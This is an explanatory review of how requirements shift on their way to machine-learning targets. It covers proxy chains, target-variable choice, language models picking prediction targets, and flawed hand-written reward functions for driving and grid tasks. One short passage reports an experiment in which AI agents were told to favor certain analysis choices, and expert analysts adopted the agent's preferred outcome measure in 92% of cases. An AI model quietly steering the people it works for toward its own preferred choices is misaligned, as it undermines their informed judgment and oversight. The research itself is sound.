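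The survey's percentages are less precise than they look. Alves and colleagues report confidence intervals about half a percentage point wide, but with some 170 answers per question, even a random sample would have a margin of error of around seven points either way. The sample was also not random, because the researchers sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media, and most answers came from their own countries. The one-point gap between notebooks and user stories is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between data scientists and requirements engineers is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

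The smallest of these studies best explains how a requirement can be written down but not understood. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One said that customers don't understand the measures data scientists use to judge a model. Another gave an example that works out as follows. A client wants a program to find faulty records in a database of 1,000, of which 100 are faulty, and the contract requires 90% accuracy. A program that never reports a fault is right about the 900 good records, so it meets the contract without finding any faulty ones. A better measure is recall, the share of faulty records that the program finds, and here it is zero.

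A client can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a company wants to pick out women aged 20 to 40, who make up 15% of its customers, and 60% of the people a model picks are in that group. The client might think 60% is poor, but it is four times the 15% that picking at random would give. The data scientist who described this case preferred to report that ratio, called lift, because most people don't realize that the 60% has to be judged against how common the group is. In both examples, the client could sign a requirement containing a precise number without understanding what it meant.

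Accuracy may not be the client's top priority. The interviewee who worked in finance said that customers usually preferred a model whose decisions they could explain, even if it predicted less well. This is hard to reconcile with Nahar and Lewis's finding that requirements rarely mentioned anything beyond accuracy and data protection. In the survey by Alves and colleagues, however, 38% said explainability played a major role. Respondents ticked qualities from a list, which may have reminded them of things their clients had never put in writing.

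Sometimes a requirement has to be written before anyone can know what it should contain. One interviewee understood European privacy law to require developers to know what data a model needs before they build it. But a data scientist might expect to need about 20 of 100 recorded facts about each person and be unable to say which 20 without trying them all. Asking for consent to use all 100 means collecting about 80 that the model won't use, which the legal department objects to.

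### How people's roles shape the request

Requests also change because of who is talking to whom. For *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists, half in industry and half in academia, about their work with clients. They mostly analyzed data to inform decisions and did not build models for products, but they faced the same first step. One said, "There's always a question under the question", and all ten described questioning a client about the real problem before they started any analysis.

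The same data scientist recalled a client who insisted on a hospital readmission rate, the share of patients who come back after treatment, but had no idea what data this would take. The term leaves open whether to count a patient who returns for a planned second operation, or one who comes back a year later with a broken arm. Another interviewee asked clients to sketch the tables they hoped to publish. A client who can't define a term may still be able to say which columns the table should have.

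A data scientist needs some standing to ask such questions. Clients are often senior executives or professors whose grants pay the data scientist's salary, and some have already decided on the answer. Kross and Guo give the example of a design manager who believes one version of a web page will sell more and wants data to back this up. Seven of the ten talked about building credibility over time and drawing on it when they had to lower a client's expectations. A newcomer hasn't built that credibility and may simply write down what the client said.

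Half of the interviewees said, unprompted, that clients saw their technical work as "magic". One disliked being told to go away, do the magic and come back with the numbers. A client who sees the work this way is unlikely to ask how the analyst defined readmission, so a wrong guess can go unnoticed until the results arrive.

Power can also lie with the developers. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them mainly as data collectors and gave them standardized, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and responded with discipline. A farmer filling in a form about crop disease may know that it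 leaves out the most important sign, but have little chance to say so under such an arrangement. The developer may then mistake the farmer's improvised answers for carelessness.

Both studies rely only on accounts from technical staff. The data scientists described clients who didn't know what they wanted, and the developers described experts who didn't follow instructions. Clients and farmers might have explained the same failures differently, for instance by saying that the technical staff never asked them.

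*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 163 papers and lists the concerns of each role. Business experts are concerned with business goals, accuracy and fairness, domain experts with explaining the data and how things work, and data scientists with defining the task. The review summarizes what researchers write about, so it doesn't show that teams actually work this way, but like the survey, it places the decision with the people who build the model.

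### Teams that work with language models

Language models seem to make the first hand-off easier because experts can write rules for them in plain English. In two recent studies, researchers observed experts and developers at work, which avoids some of the problems of self-report.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo et al., 2025) reports observations of 19 workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held between January and April 2024. Nine mental-health clinicians sorted examples of what users might say to a chatbot and drafted rules for how it should answer. One clinician pointed out that minimizing a client's feelings can help in therapy, but thought it would be hard for a model to tell when, so the group wrote a rule against it. The clinicians had already translated their own intent by writing down what they thought a model could do instead of what a good therapist would do.

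They could not check that supposition because the workshops gave them no model that followed their rules. One worried that a rule that seemed sensible might have unforeseen consequences. The group also spent a lot of time on wording. The facilitators thought language models could polish much of it later, provided the clinicians had supplied enough of their expertise.

The clinicians shared more of that expertise after reading example conversations. One said the model should ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the user had. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted to know what users could afford to pay for therapy, so that the model could refer them to suitable services. These look like habits that experienced clinicians might not think to mention until a case calls for them. Feng and colleagues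 leave the step from a rough draft to a production-ready policy to future work. The clinicians all worked in the United States, and OpenAI and its partners recruited and paid them.

*LLARS* (2026) presents a shared workspace where experts in online counseling can try out instructions on a language model themselves. The experts said this gave them a feeling for how to phrase a task to get the result they wanted. Both they and the developers preferred the workspace to passing documents back and forth. The evidence is interviews with six experts and three developers who used the tool, reported in the same paper that presents it.

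The other observational study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), followed a university team that was training a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One researcher joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, recorded 70.8 hours of observation and read the team's messages. Three developers worked with the university's teaching consultants, who had good reasons to help because they trusted the institution, shared the project's aims and would be shaping a tool for their own community.

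The developers needed model conversations to train the chatbot on, but the consultants got tired of the repetitive work and supplied fewer than the developers wanted. The developers then used data augmentation to expand the small set of examples into a larger one. They wrote the evaluation criteria together with the consultants, some of whom struggled because they knew little about AI. Some also had misgivings about putting their professional knowledge into training data. The team's evaluation combined the consultants' opinions, the developers' own judgment, and scores from a language model.

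Each of these substitutes keeps a project moving, but a developer who stands in for a teaching consultant can't apply any of the consultant's standards that the developer hasn't picked up. Similarly, augmented examples can vary what the consultants provided but can't add advice the consultants never gave. The study covers one small team, and the observer was a member of it, though they avoided leading any of its work.

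Most companies that use language models don't train them. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on such models, mostly by sending requests to another company's model (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Many relied on "vibe checks", reading some outputs and judging informally whether they were good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a reasonable response to systems whose behavior varies and whose important qualities are hard to define. A vibe check can catch a breach of a tacit requirement if the reader holds that requirement, but it leaves no record of what the reader was looking for, so the next reader has to start again.

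Some teams had collected plenty of evaluation results but still could not use them to improve their systems. They couldn't tell whether a failure came from their written instructions, the part of the system that looks up documents, or the model itself. Such a team may know that its product does not do what the client asked, but not whether rewriting the request would fix it. These findings rely on self-reports, and the researchers did not interview the clients.

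A larger study at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues summarize, combined 26 interviews with 332 survey responses, and 46.5% reported choosing their measures of quality ad hoc. The researchers also describe an earlier study of people who worked on computer-generated text, most of them academics. When interviewers asked about their goals for the quality of the text, some answered with a measurement, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word.

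## Choosing something measurable to predict

Once somebody has written a request down, a data scientist still has to find a recorded quantity to represent it. Few organizations record who is a "good customer" or a "hard-working student", so data scientists usually settle for a proxy. They often reach it through several substitutions, each made for a sensible reason.

### From lead quality to a credit score of 500

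Passi and Barocas followed one such series of substitutions from beginning to end. It took place in 2017 at CarCorp, their name for a subsidiary of the e-commerce company they studied. CarCorp collected details from people who needed a car loan but had a poor or limited credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

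Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some judged by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone on the business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they settled on financeability, meaning whether the dealer could get the person a loan. This measure ignored the dealer's stock, although a dealer without a suitable car may lose a customer who qualifies for a loan. The measure also reflected only the business team's idea of what dealers wanted.

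Dealers had different approval rules, so one might finance a person whom another would turn down. The teams therefore decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead instead. This was arguably an improvement, but the model would need records of whom each dealer had approved. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, yet few dealers told it their decisions, because they had little to gain by it. The data scientists asked the business team to start collecting approval records. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

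The teams chose to predict credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. Ron, a business analyst, described two people with the same age, income and housing payment. A dealer could finance only one of them, because their credit scores were far apart. CarCorp couldn't look the scores up itself, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act required a person's explicit consent to get an exact score from a credit bureau, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that didn't make loans. It had approximate scores for about 10% of its leads, from business partners and outside lending agencies. These improved its predictions of who could get a loan, so the teams set out to predict scores for the other 90%. Predicting credit scores left out the differences between dealers, because a person has the same score whichever dealer receives the lead.

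The approximate scores came as ranges, and suppliers divided the scale differently. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, another 451–500 and 501–550. The data scientist, Alex, couldn't use these ranges as categories because they overlapped, so a score of 510 would fall in two of them. While Alex was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the model only needed to predict whether a person's score was above 500. This made a score of 510 equivalent to 590, and someone with 490 counted as unfinanceable even if a particular dealer had approved such people before.

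The shortcut didn't fully solve the range problem either, because 500 falls inside 476–525 and many leads were in that range. At best, Alex's models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but Alex couldn't tell without buying it whether it would be useful, and the team decided not to buy it. The project stopped two months later.

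Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies. The credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for financeability, which stood for quality. The last proxy in such a chain can be a poor measure of the original concept even if each proxy closely matches the one before it. Suppose each proxy agrees with the one before it 80% of the time, and the errors at different links are unrelated. After two links, the proxy agrees with the original concept 68% of the time, because both links are right in 64% of cases and two errors cancel out in another 4%. After three links, agreement falls to 61%. A model that predicted the last proxy perfectly would then be wrong about quality for about two leads in five, and testing its accuracy against that proxy would not reveal the errors. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often CarCorp's real proxies agreed.

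By the end, staff were also describing the problem differently. Ron explained the failure by saying that people have thousands of reasons for bad credit, such as gambling or divorce, and that CarCorp had no way of knowing most of them. Nearly all its leads had poor credit, so the model had to tell one kind of low score from another. This is a good explanation of why it was hard to predict whether a score was above 500, but not of why CarCorp couldn't send dealers better leads, the original goal. Sending people to dealers who stocked the car they wanted, for example, would have required data on dealers' stock but no credit scores.

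Business analysts took part throughout and proposed the 500 cutoff themselves, so poor communication between the business and technical sides can't account for all this. The changes also affected borrowers, who had no say. Matching would send most people to whichever dealer was most likely to finance them, but with the cutoff, people scoring below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't think matching is clearly fairer, because it would copy any bias in dealers' past decisions, whereas a cutoff might prompt dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended largely on the available data and the cost of getting more.

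### Five ways to change a target

Data scientists outside CarCorp describe similar substitutions. *Measurement as Bricolage* takes its title from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand. It reports interviews from late 2023 with eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then chose a target for an invented one. The paper identifies five criteria that data scientists balance when they choose a target.

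| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the concept? | A long stay in an emergency department may reflect short staffing, not how sick the patient is |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it accurately? | One data scientist went ahead only if the model reached a set score |
| Simplicity | Can people explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring team rejected a model with several targets because it made the code less reliable |
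| Portability | Will it work somewhere else? | A team used coarse veterinary records so that its model could work in different clinics |
| Resource requirements | What does it cost to set up and maintain? | A developer of math software didn't want to take up more class time with tests |

When a target fell short on one of these, the data scientists changed it, and the researchers sort the changes into five strategies.

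**Piggybacking** means borrowing a target or a measure of success from earlier work. The essay-scoring team graded essays from one to six and judged its model by the field's most prominent measure of agreement with human graders. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six. That makes sense if the measure penalizes large errors more heavily, because a score of five is off by at most one point when an essay might deserve a four, a five or a six. But some students would rewrite an essay 30 to 60 times to get a perfect score. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against some chance of a six. Students needed the top mark to be attainable, and the team seems to have noticed this only after seeing what the model did.

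**Composing** combines several recorded outcomes. One data scientist wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students. They predicted each student's grades from standardized test scores and measured work ethic as the difference between actual and predicted grades, so grades lower than predicted indicated a poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, they noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched who stayed in college and graduated. This is some evidence of validity, but many things besides laziness can lower grades relative to test scores. A student who works night shifts could look lazy on this measure and might also be more likely to drop out.

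Combined targets can also be hard to defend to colleagues. Another interviewee built a model that inferred students' "engagement" from several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that these colleagues accepted as "hard data", while acknowledging that the combined version was in some ways more valid.

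**Swapping** replaces one outcome with another, as CarCorp did. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease. The patient measurements used as inputs were closely related to the researcher's definition of kidney disease, so the model may partly have been predicting information already in its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more if the model were being used in a clinic.

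**Bridging** is for cases in which a trusted measure exists but is available for only a few cases. The developer of math software wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped poor readers, but had reading-test scores from only a few schools. A colleague's paper suggested that performance on an early lesson was a good proxy for reading ability. The developer's team trained a model on how students worked through that lesson, checked it against the available scores, and then used it for all students. The new lessons appeared to help poor readers considerably. CarCorp could have checked its 500 cutoff in the same way against the approvals it had from a few dealers, but Passi and Barocas mention only market research and word of mouth as support for it.

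**Refining** means making small corrections to a definition. One data scientist needed to label animals with particular diseases, but veterinary medicine had no detailed classification like the one for human patients, and vets couldn't say offhand how to recognize diabetes in a dog's records. The data scientist wrote a draft rule and applied it. A vet then used the clinical notes to find animals the rule had mislabeled, and they changed the rule, for instance by adding a condition on white blood cell count. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped when the definition covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

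### A cutoff for accuracy but not for validity

The interviewees knew that their targets were imperfect, but they were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had hard cutoffs for performance. One required an AUC of 0.7 before going ahead with a project. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. No interviewee described a comparable cutoff for validity. They tolerated weaknesses in validity if the stakes seemed low or if they could compensate in another way, such as by changing the user interface.

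The researchers think this is because performance is measured by a single number, while judging validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence. The difference matters more when a team changes its target repeatedly. Because a low AUC can stop a project and a doubtful target often won't, each round of changes is more likely to improve the AUC than the target's validity. In several projects, the interviewees had relaxed their standard of validity to get better performance or a simpler model, which the researchers call "standard erosion".

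The AUC cutoffs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have no scientific basis. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found more than expected just above these cutoffs and fewer just below. Researchers can get past a cutoff by replacing the outcome with a proxy. White and colleagues list this along with other methods, such as leaving out patients who are hard to predict or trying hundreds of models, but their data can't show how often researchers used any particular method. Selective publication may also explain part of the pattern, although they found a similar one in a journal that welcomes negative results.

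An experiment gives more direct evidence that visible performance scores influence the choice of target. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose targets for two models. One model was meant to identify students whose mental health had suffered from COVID-19, and the other students whose academic performance had. For each model, participants could use one of ten yes/no outcomes from a student survey or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The software trained a model on any target they tried and displayed the share of affected students that the model found. Some versions also recommended targets or displayed a relevance score, an automated estimate of how close a target's wording was to the goal.

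Participants who received no recommendations or relevance scores began with relevant targets but gradually moved toward ones that a model could predict better. Those who saw recommendations ranked by performance also ended up with less relevant targets. Participants who saw relevance scores chose more relevant targets and accepted lower performance. Yet in every version, participants typically described their final choice as "moderately relevant", so those whose targets had become less relevant apparently didn't notice.

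Guo and colleagues first measured relevance with the same automated score that some participants had seen, which alone could have produced the result. But the pattern was the same when they used a scale built from the participants' own judgments. A more serious limitation is that they picked the survey outcomes to make relevance and performance conflict, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in real projects. Professionals who know their field may also be less swayed by a performance score than the students were.

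Giving up some relevance for accuracy is sometimes right. Guo and colleagues mention models that warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would prefer a warning 12 hours ahead, but if a model can warn reliably only three hours ahead, the shorter warning may help patients more. Doctors could make that decision if asked, but not if a data scientist shortens the warning time to raise the AUC and reports only the new score.

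### The case for improvising

*Measurement as Bricolage* defends improvising partly by arguing that scarcity prompts good ideas. Most teams can't collect all the data a plan would call for, so they have to find new uses for the data they have. The developer of the reading proxy said that with unlimited data, the team would have gathered test scores and had no reason to look for a proxy. The paper therefore opposes pre-registration, which would make data scientists commit to a target before they train any models. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a study of data science in a corporation, is also tolerant of improvising and describes the resulting analysis as "imperfect but ultimately pragmatic and workable".

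The animal-disease project is the best argument for this view. No one could have written that definition in advance, because the vet had to see wrongly labeled animals to say what was missing. Each round brought the target closer to what vets meant by the disease. The diabetes researcher also improvised, but switched outcomes because the new one was easier to predict, and the switch made the model's success harder to interpret. So the interviews support improvising when someone who understands the concept checks each version. They support improvising in general much less, especially since the accounts of success come from the data scientists themselves. The study's researchers recruited these data scientists through their own professional networks and did not interview the teachers, clinicians or students involved.

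Improvising also depends on noticing what is wrong, and some flaws don't lower the performance score. One interviewee was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have celiac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but the interviewee then realized that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked sick, so the model had learned nothing about the ordinary patients it was supposed to screen. The interviewee noticed this because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and someone without that interest might have put the model into use. The team found no way around the problem and gave up the project. The interviewee later learned of a statistical method that suited the data.

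The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that teams set a minimum standard for each of the five criteria before they start, and then change the target as often as they like. A minimum for validity would be harder to write than one for AUC, but it wouldn't have to cover every aspect of validity. For example, CarCorp could have required any substitute target to agree with most of the dealer approvals it did have. That would have tested whether credit scores predicted dealers' decisions, but not whether a loan approval was what dealers meant by a good lead.

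### When an AI model chooses the target

Data scientists increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and a request that doesn't specify the target leaves the choice to the model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a flaw that arises when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes. Like the flaw in the celiac project, it can leave accuracy scores high.

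One of their settings is a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be harmed if nobody intervenes. The available proxy for harm is whether someone reports the child again within six months. Suppose the records include 100 children with similar histories. Workers investigated 50 of them and arranged help, and 5 of those were reported again. They left the other 50 alone, and 20 were reported again. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk for such a child at 25%, but the risk without an investigation is 40%. The model would underestimate the risk most for the children whom an investigation helps most.

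In symbols, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, $X$ is what the workers know about the child, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome if nobody investigates. The model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average recorded outcome for children with the same $X$, but the workers need $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$. Training only on children whom nobody investigated fixes this if the workers' past decisions depended on nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts. But if they investigated the children who sounded most at risk on the phone, the remaining children were safer than average, and even 40% is too low.

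Zhang and Coston gave each model a description of the task and data, with or without a plain-language explanation of how past decisions affected outcomes and when workers would use the predictions. The explanation didn't name the correct target. The table gives the share of responses whose code used an accepted method for estimating that target.

| Setting | Six older models, no explanation | Five newer models, no explanation | Older models, with explanation | Newer models, with explanation |
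|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the data came from a famous job-training study that researchers often use to teach and test methods for this problem. Another language model graded the code without running it. One of the researchers checked a sample and almost always agreed with the grades on this measure.

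The newer models were evidently able to handle the problem, since nearly all of them did so after a short explanation. Without it, they mostly predicted the outcome named in the request. Predicting what happens without an investigation was a tacit requirement, which the models often recognized but did not act on. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the text mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of those responses did warn that the predictions were not estimates of the risk if no investigation took place. An analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would get a model that worked but predicted the wrong quantity.

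Analysts may not question the choice of outcome measure. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents randomly instructed to favor certain choices. In 92% of cases, the analysts chose the outcome measure their agent favored.

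## Reward functions written by hand

A data scientist who chooses a prediction target picks one recorded quantity. An engineer who writes a reward function usually has to combine several. A self-driving car, for instance, should make progress, avoid crashes and keep its passengers comfortable. The usual form is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures one thing, such as meters traveled, and its weight $w$ sets how many points each unit adds or subtracts. Anyone can read the formula and work out what it favors before training starts, although few engineers seem to do so. A reward model trained on people's comparisons has no such formula to read.

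### The price of a crash

Suppose an engineer awards a car 1 point for each meter of progress and deducts 2,000 points for a crash. The penalty is offset by two kilometers of progress, even though it looks severe next to a single point. A car that crashes every three kilometers gains a net 1,000 points per crash, while a parked car gains nothing. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car averages more than two kilometers per crash. That threshold is the ratio of the two weights, and the engineer may never have thought about it.

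Adding a term can change the price of a crash even if the other weights stay the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, analyze a published reward for crossing an intersection. The car gets 1 point for reaching the other side and loses 10 for a collision. With only those two terms, trying to cross would beat waiting if the car made more than ten safe crossings per crash. But the car also loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so waiting out the 20-second limit costs it 1 point. A safe crossing that takes four seconds now earns 0.8 points, and a crash halfway across costs 10.1. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, crossing and waiting are equally good when

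$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.835$, or about five safe crossings per crash, so a small time penalty has halved the safety that the formula requires.

Mistakes about units can do more damage. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per meter of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe its units, it deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimeter. It deducts 2 points, 100,000 times as much, for straying completely into the opposite lane. A crash also ends the drive, so the car can't earn points on the rest of the route. But it keeps the points it already has, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route still finishes about 500 points ahead of a parked one.

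### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving rewards |
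|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of for an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly gave such points |
| Preference order | A higher score for the drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more risk than people would accept | None of 9 required driving more safely than a drunk teenager |
| Loopholes | Bad behavior that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, at least one subtle one |
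| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about but the reward ignores | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that penalize the same harm | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the trained car looks right | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the publication | 9 of 10 |

The comparison with a drunk teenager uses the same break-even calculation as above. The most cautious of the nine rewards broke even at about one kilometer per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives about 2,000 times as far between collisions. The crash penalty in the invented formula above would have to be about 2 million points to require even that much safety.

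These results depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But no reasonable change in the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap. The researchers who wrote these rewards were mostly training cars in simulators, and Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn that work.

Engineers also have a practical reason to set low penalties. A car that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is high enough, it learns to stay put. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, or starting with a car that already drives fairly well. Either way, the engineer would have to write down the proper value, which someone else could then question.

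Shaping, the subject of the first check, has a similar motive, since it lets a car earn points before it can reach its destination. The published rewards gave cars points for staying near the center of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. One penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods are guaranteed to leave the best possible behavior unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail. The team behind the racing game did admit that its cars took slower lines through corners because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

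Rewarding outcomes, as is usually advised, also leaves some problems unsolved. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway is as good as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. Someone would still have to set a price for a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. The US Department of Transportation already prices deaths, and in 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

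*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also warns that some of the eight checks are impractical to do by hand. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, but an engineer can't list every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving.

### Thirty people and one simple task

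Driving is complicated, and there is no agreed formula for good driving to compare a published reward with. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided both difficulties by giving people a toy problem with a known answer. Their 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

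The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps and was supposed to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states (hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither). They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best got another $10.

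Participants could have written a correct reward function by giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, which restates the task. Every available algorithm could learn from that function, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best possible behavior under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also the best behavior for the task. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the rewards passed this check. Only 47% also passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so the other 53% of participants had written rewards that did not express the task, even though they could state it in one sentence.

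One participant's reasoning shows how this happened. The participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best situation, and −1 for being both, the worst. The participant thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. Each number seems reasonable as a rating of a situation, but the algorithm adds up the ratings over time, and under this reward the best behavior was to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 points per step, or up to 60 in all, without ever eating. Leaving is risky because the agent has only about a 39% chance of completing a nine-step walk to the food without getting thirsty.

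Most participants (83%) rated situations in this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. This mistake differs from leaving something out, because these participants knew exactly what the task was and gave every situation a number.

The study also found that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) "overfitted" their reward, meaning that they fitted it too closely to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retested all their attempts with three standard algorithms and counted a case as overfitting if an earlier attempt beat the final one with any of the three by about four more steps without hunger out of 200. With a threshold that low, some of the 15 cases may be minor, but others were not. One participant discarded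 a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per round with one of the algorithms and submitted one under which the same algorithm almost never fed it.

A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed only how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A reward tuned by trial and error therefore partly reflects the algorithm rather than what stakeholders asked for. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps the algorithm learn it. Stakeholders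 would then also be able to review the first.

### Reading the formula as evidence

A machine could also allow for a designer's mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that it treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it. The paper compares this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

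"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot optimizes the reward as written, it may drive straight into the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the setting they have in mind. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants and $\tilde{w}$ the weights the designer writes down. The probability of writing $\tilde{w}$ is then

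$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a route the robot might take on the test map if it followed the written weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists what the route contains, such as steps on grass. The expectation is therefore how much the designer would really like the resulting behavior. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to infer causes from evidence, to work out which $w^*$ the designer probably had in mind.

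The test map has no lava, so the designer's true opinion of lava makes no difference to the robot's behavior there. The robot therefore can't infer that opinion from the written reward and keeps its prior beliefs. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 points equally likely for crossing lava, and a detour loses 3 points. Crossing lava averages 0 points, so a robot that planned by averages would drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst plausible case, −10, so it takes the detour.

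In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the designer's system had no category for lava. But every method struggled when the robot first had to classify the terrain as dirt, grass or target. The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will need to ask the designer questions.

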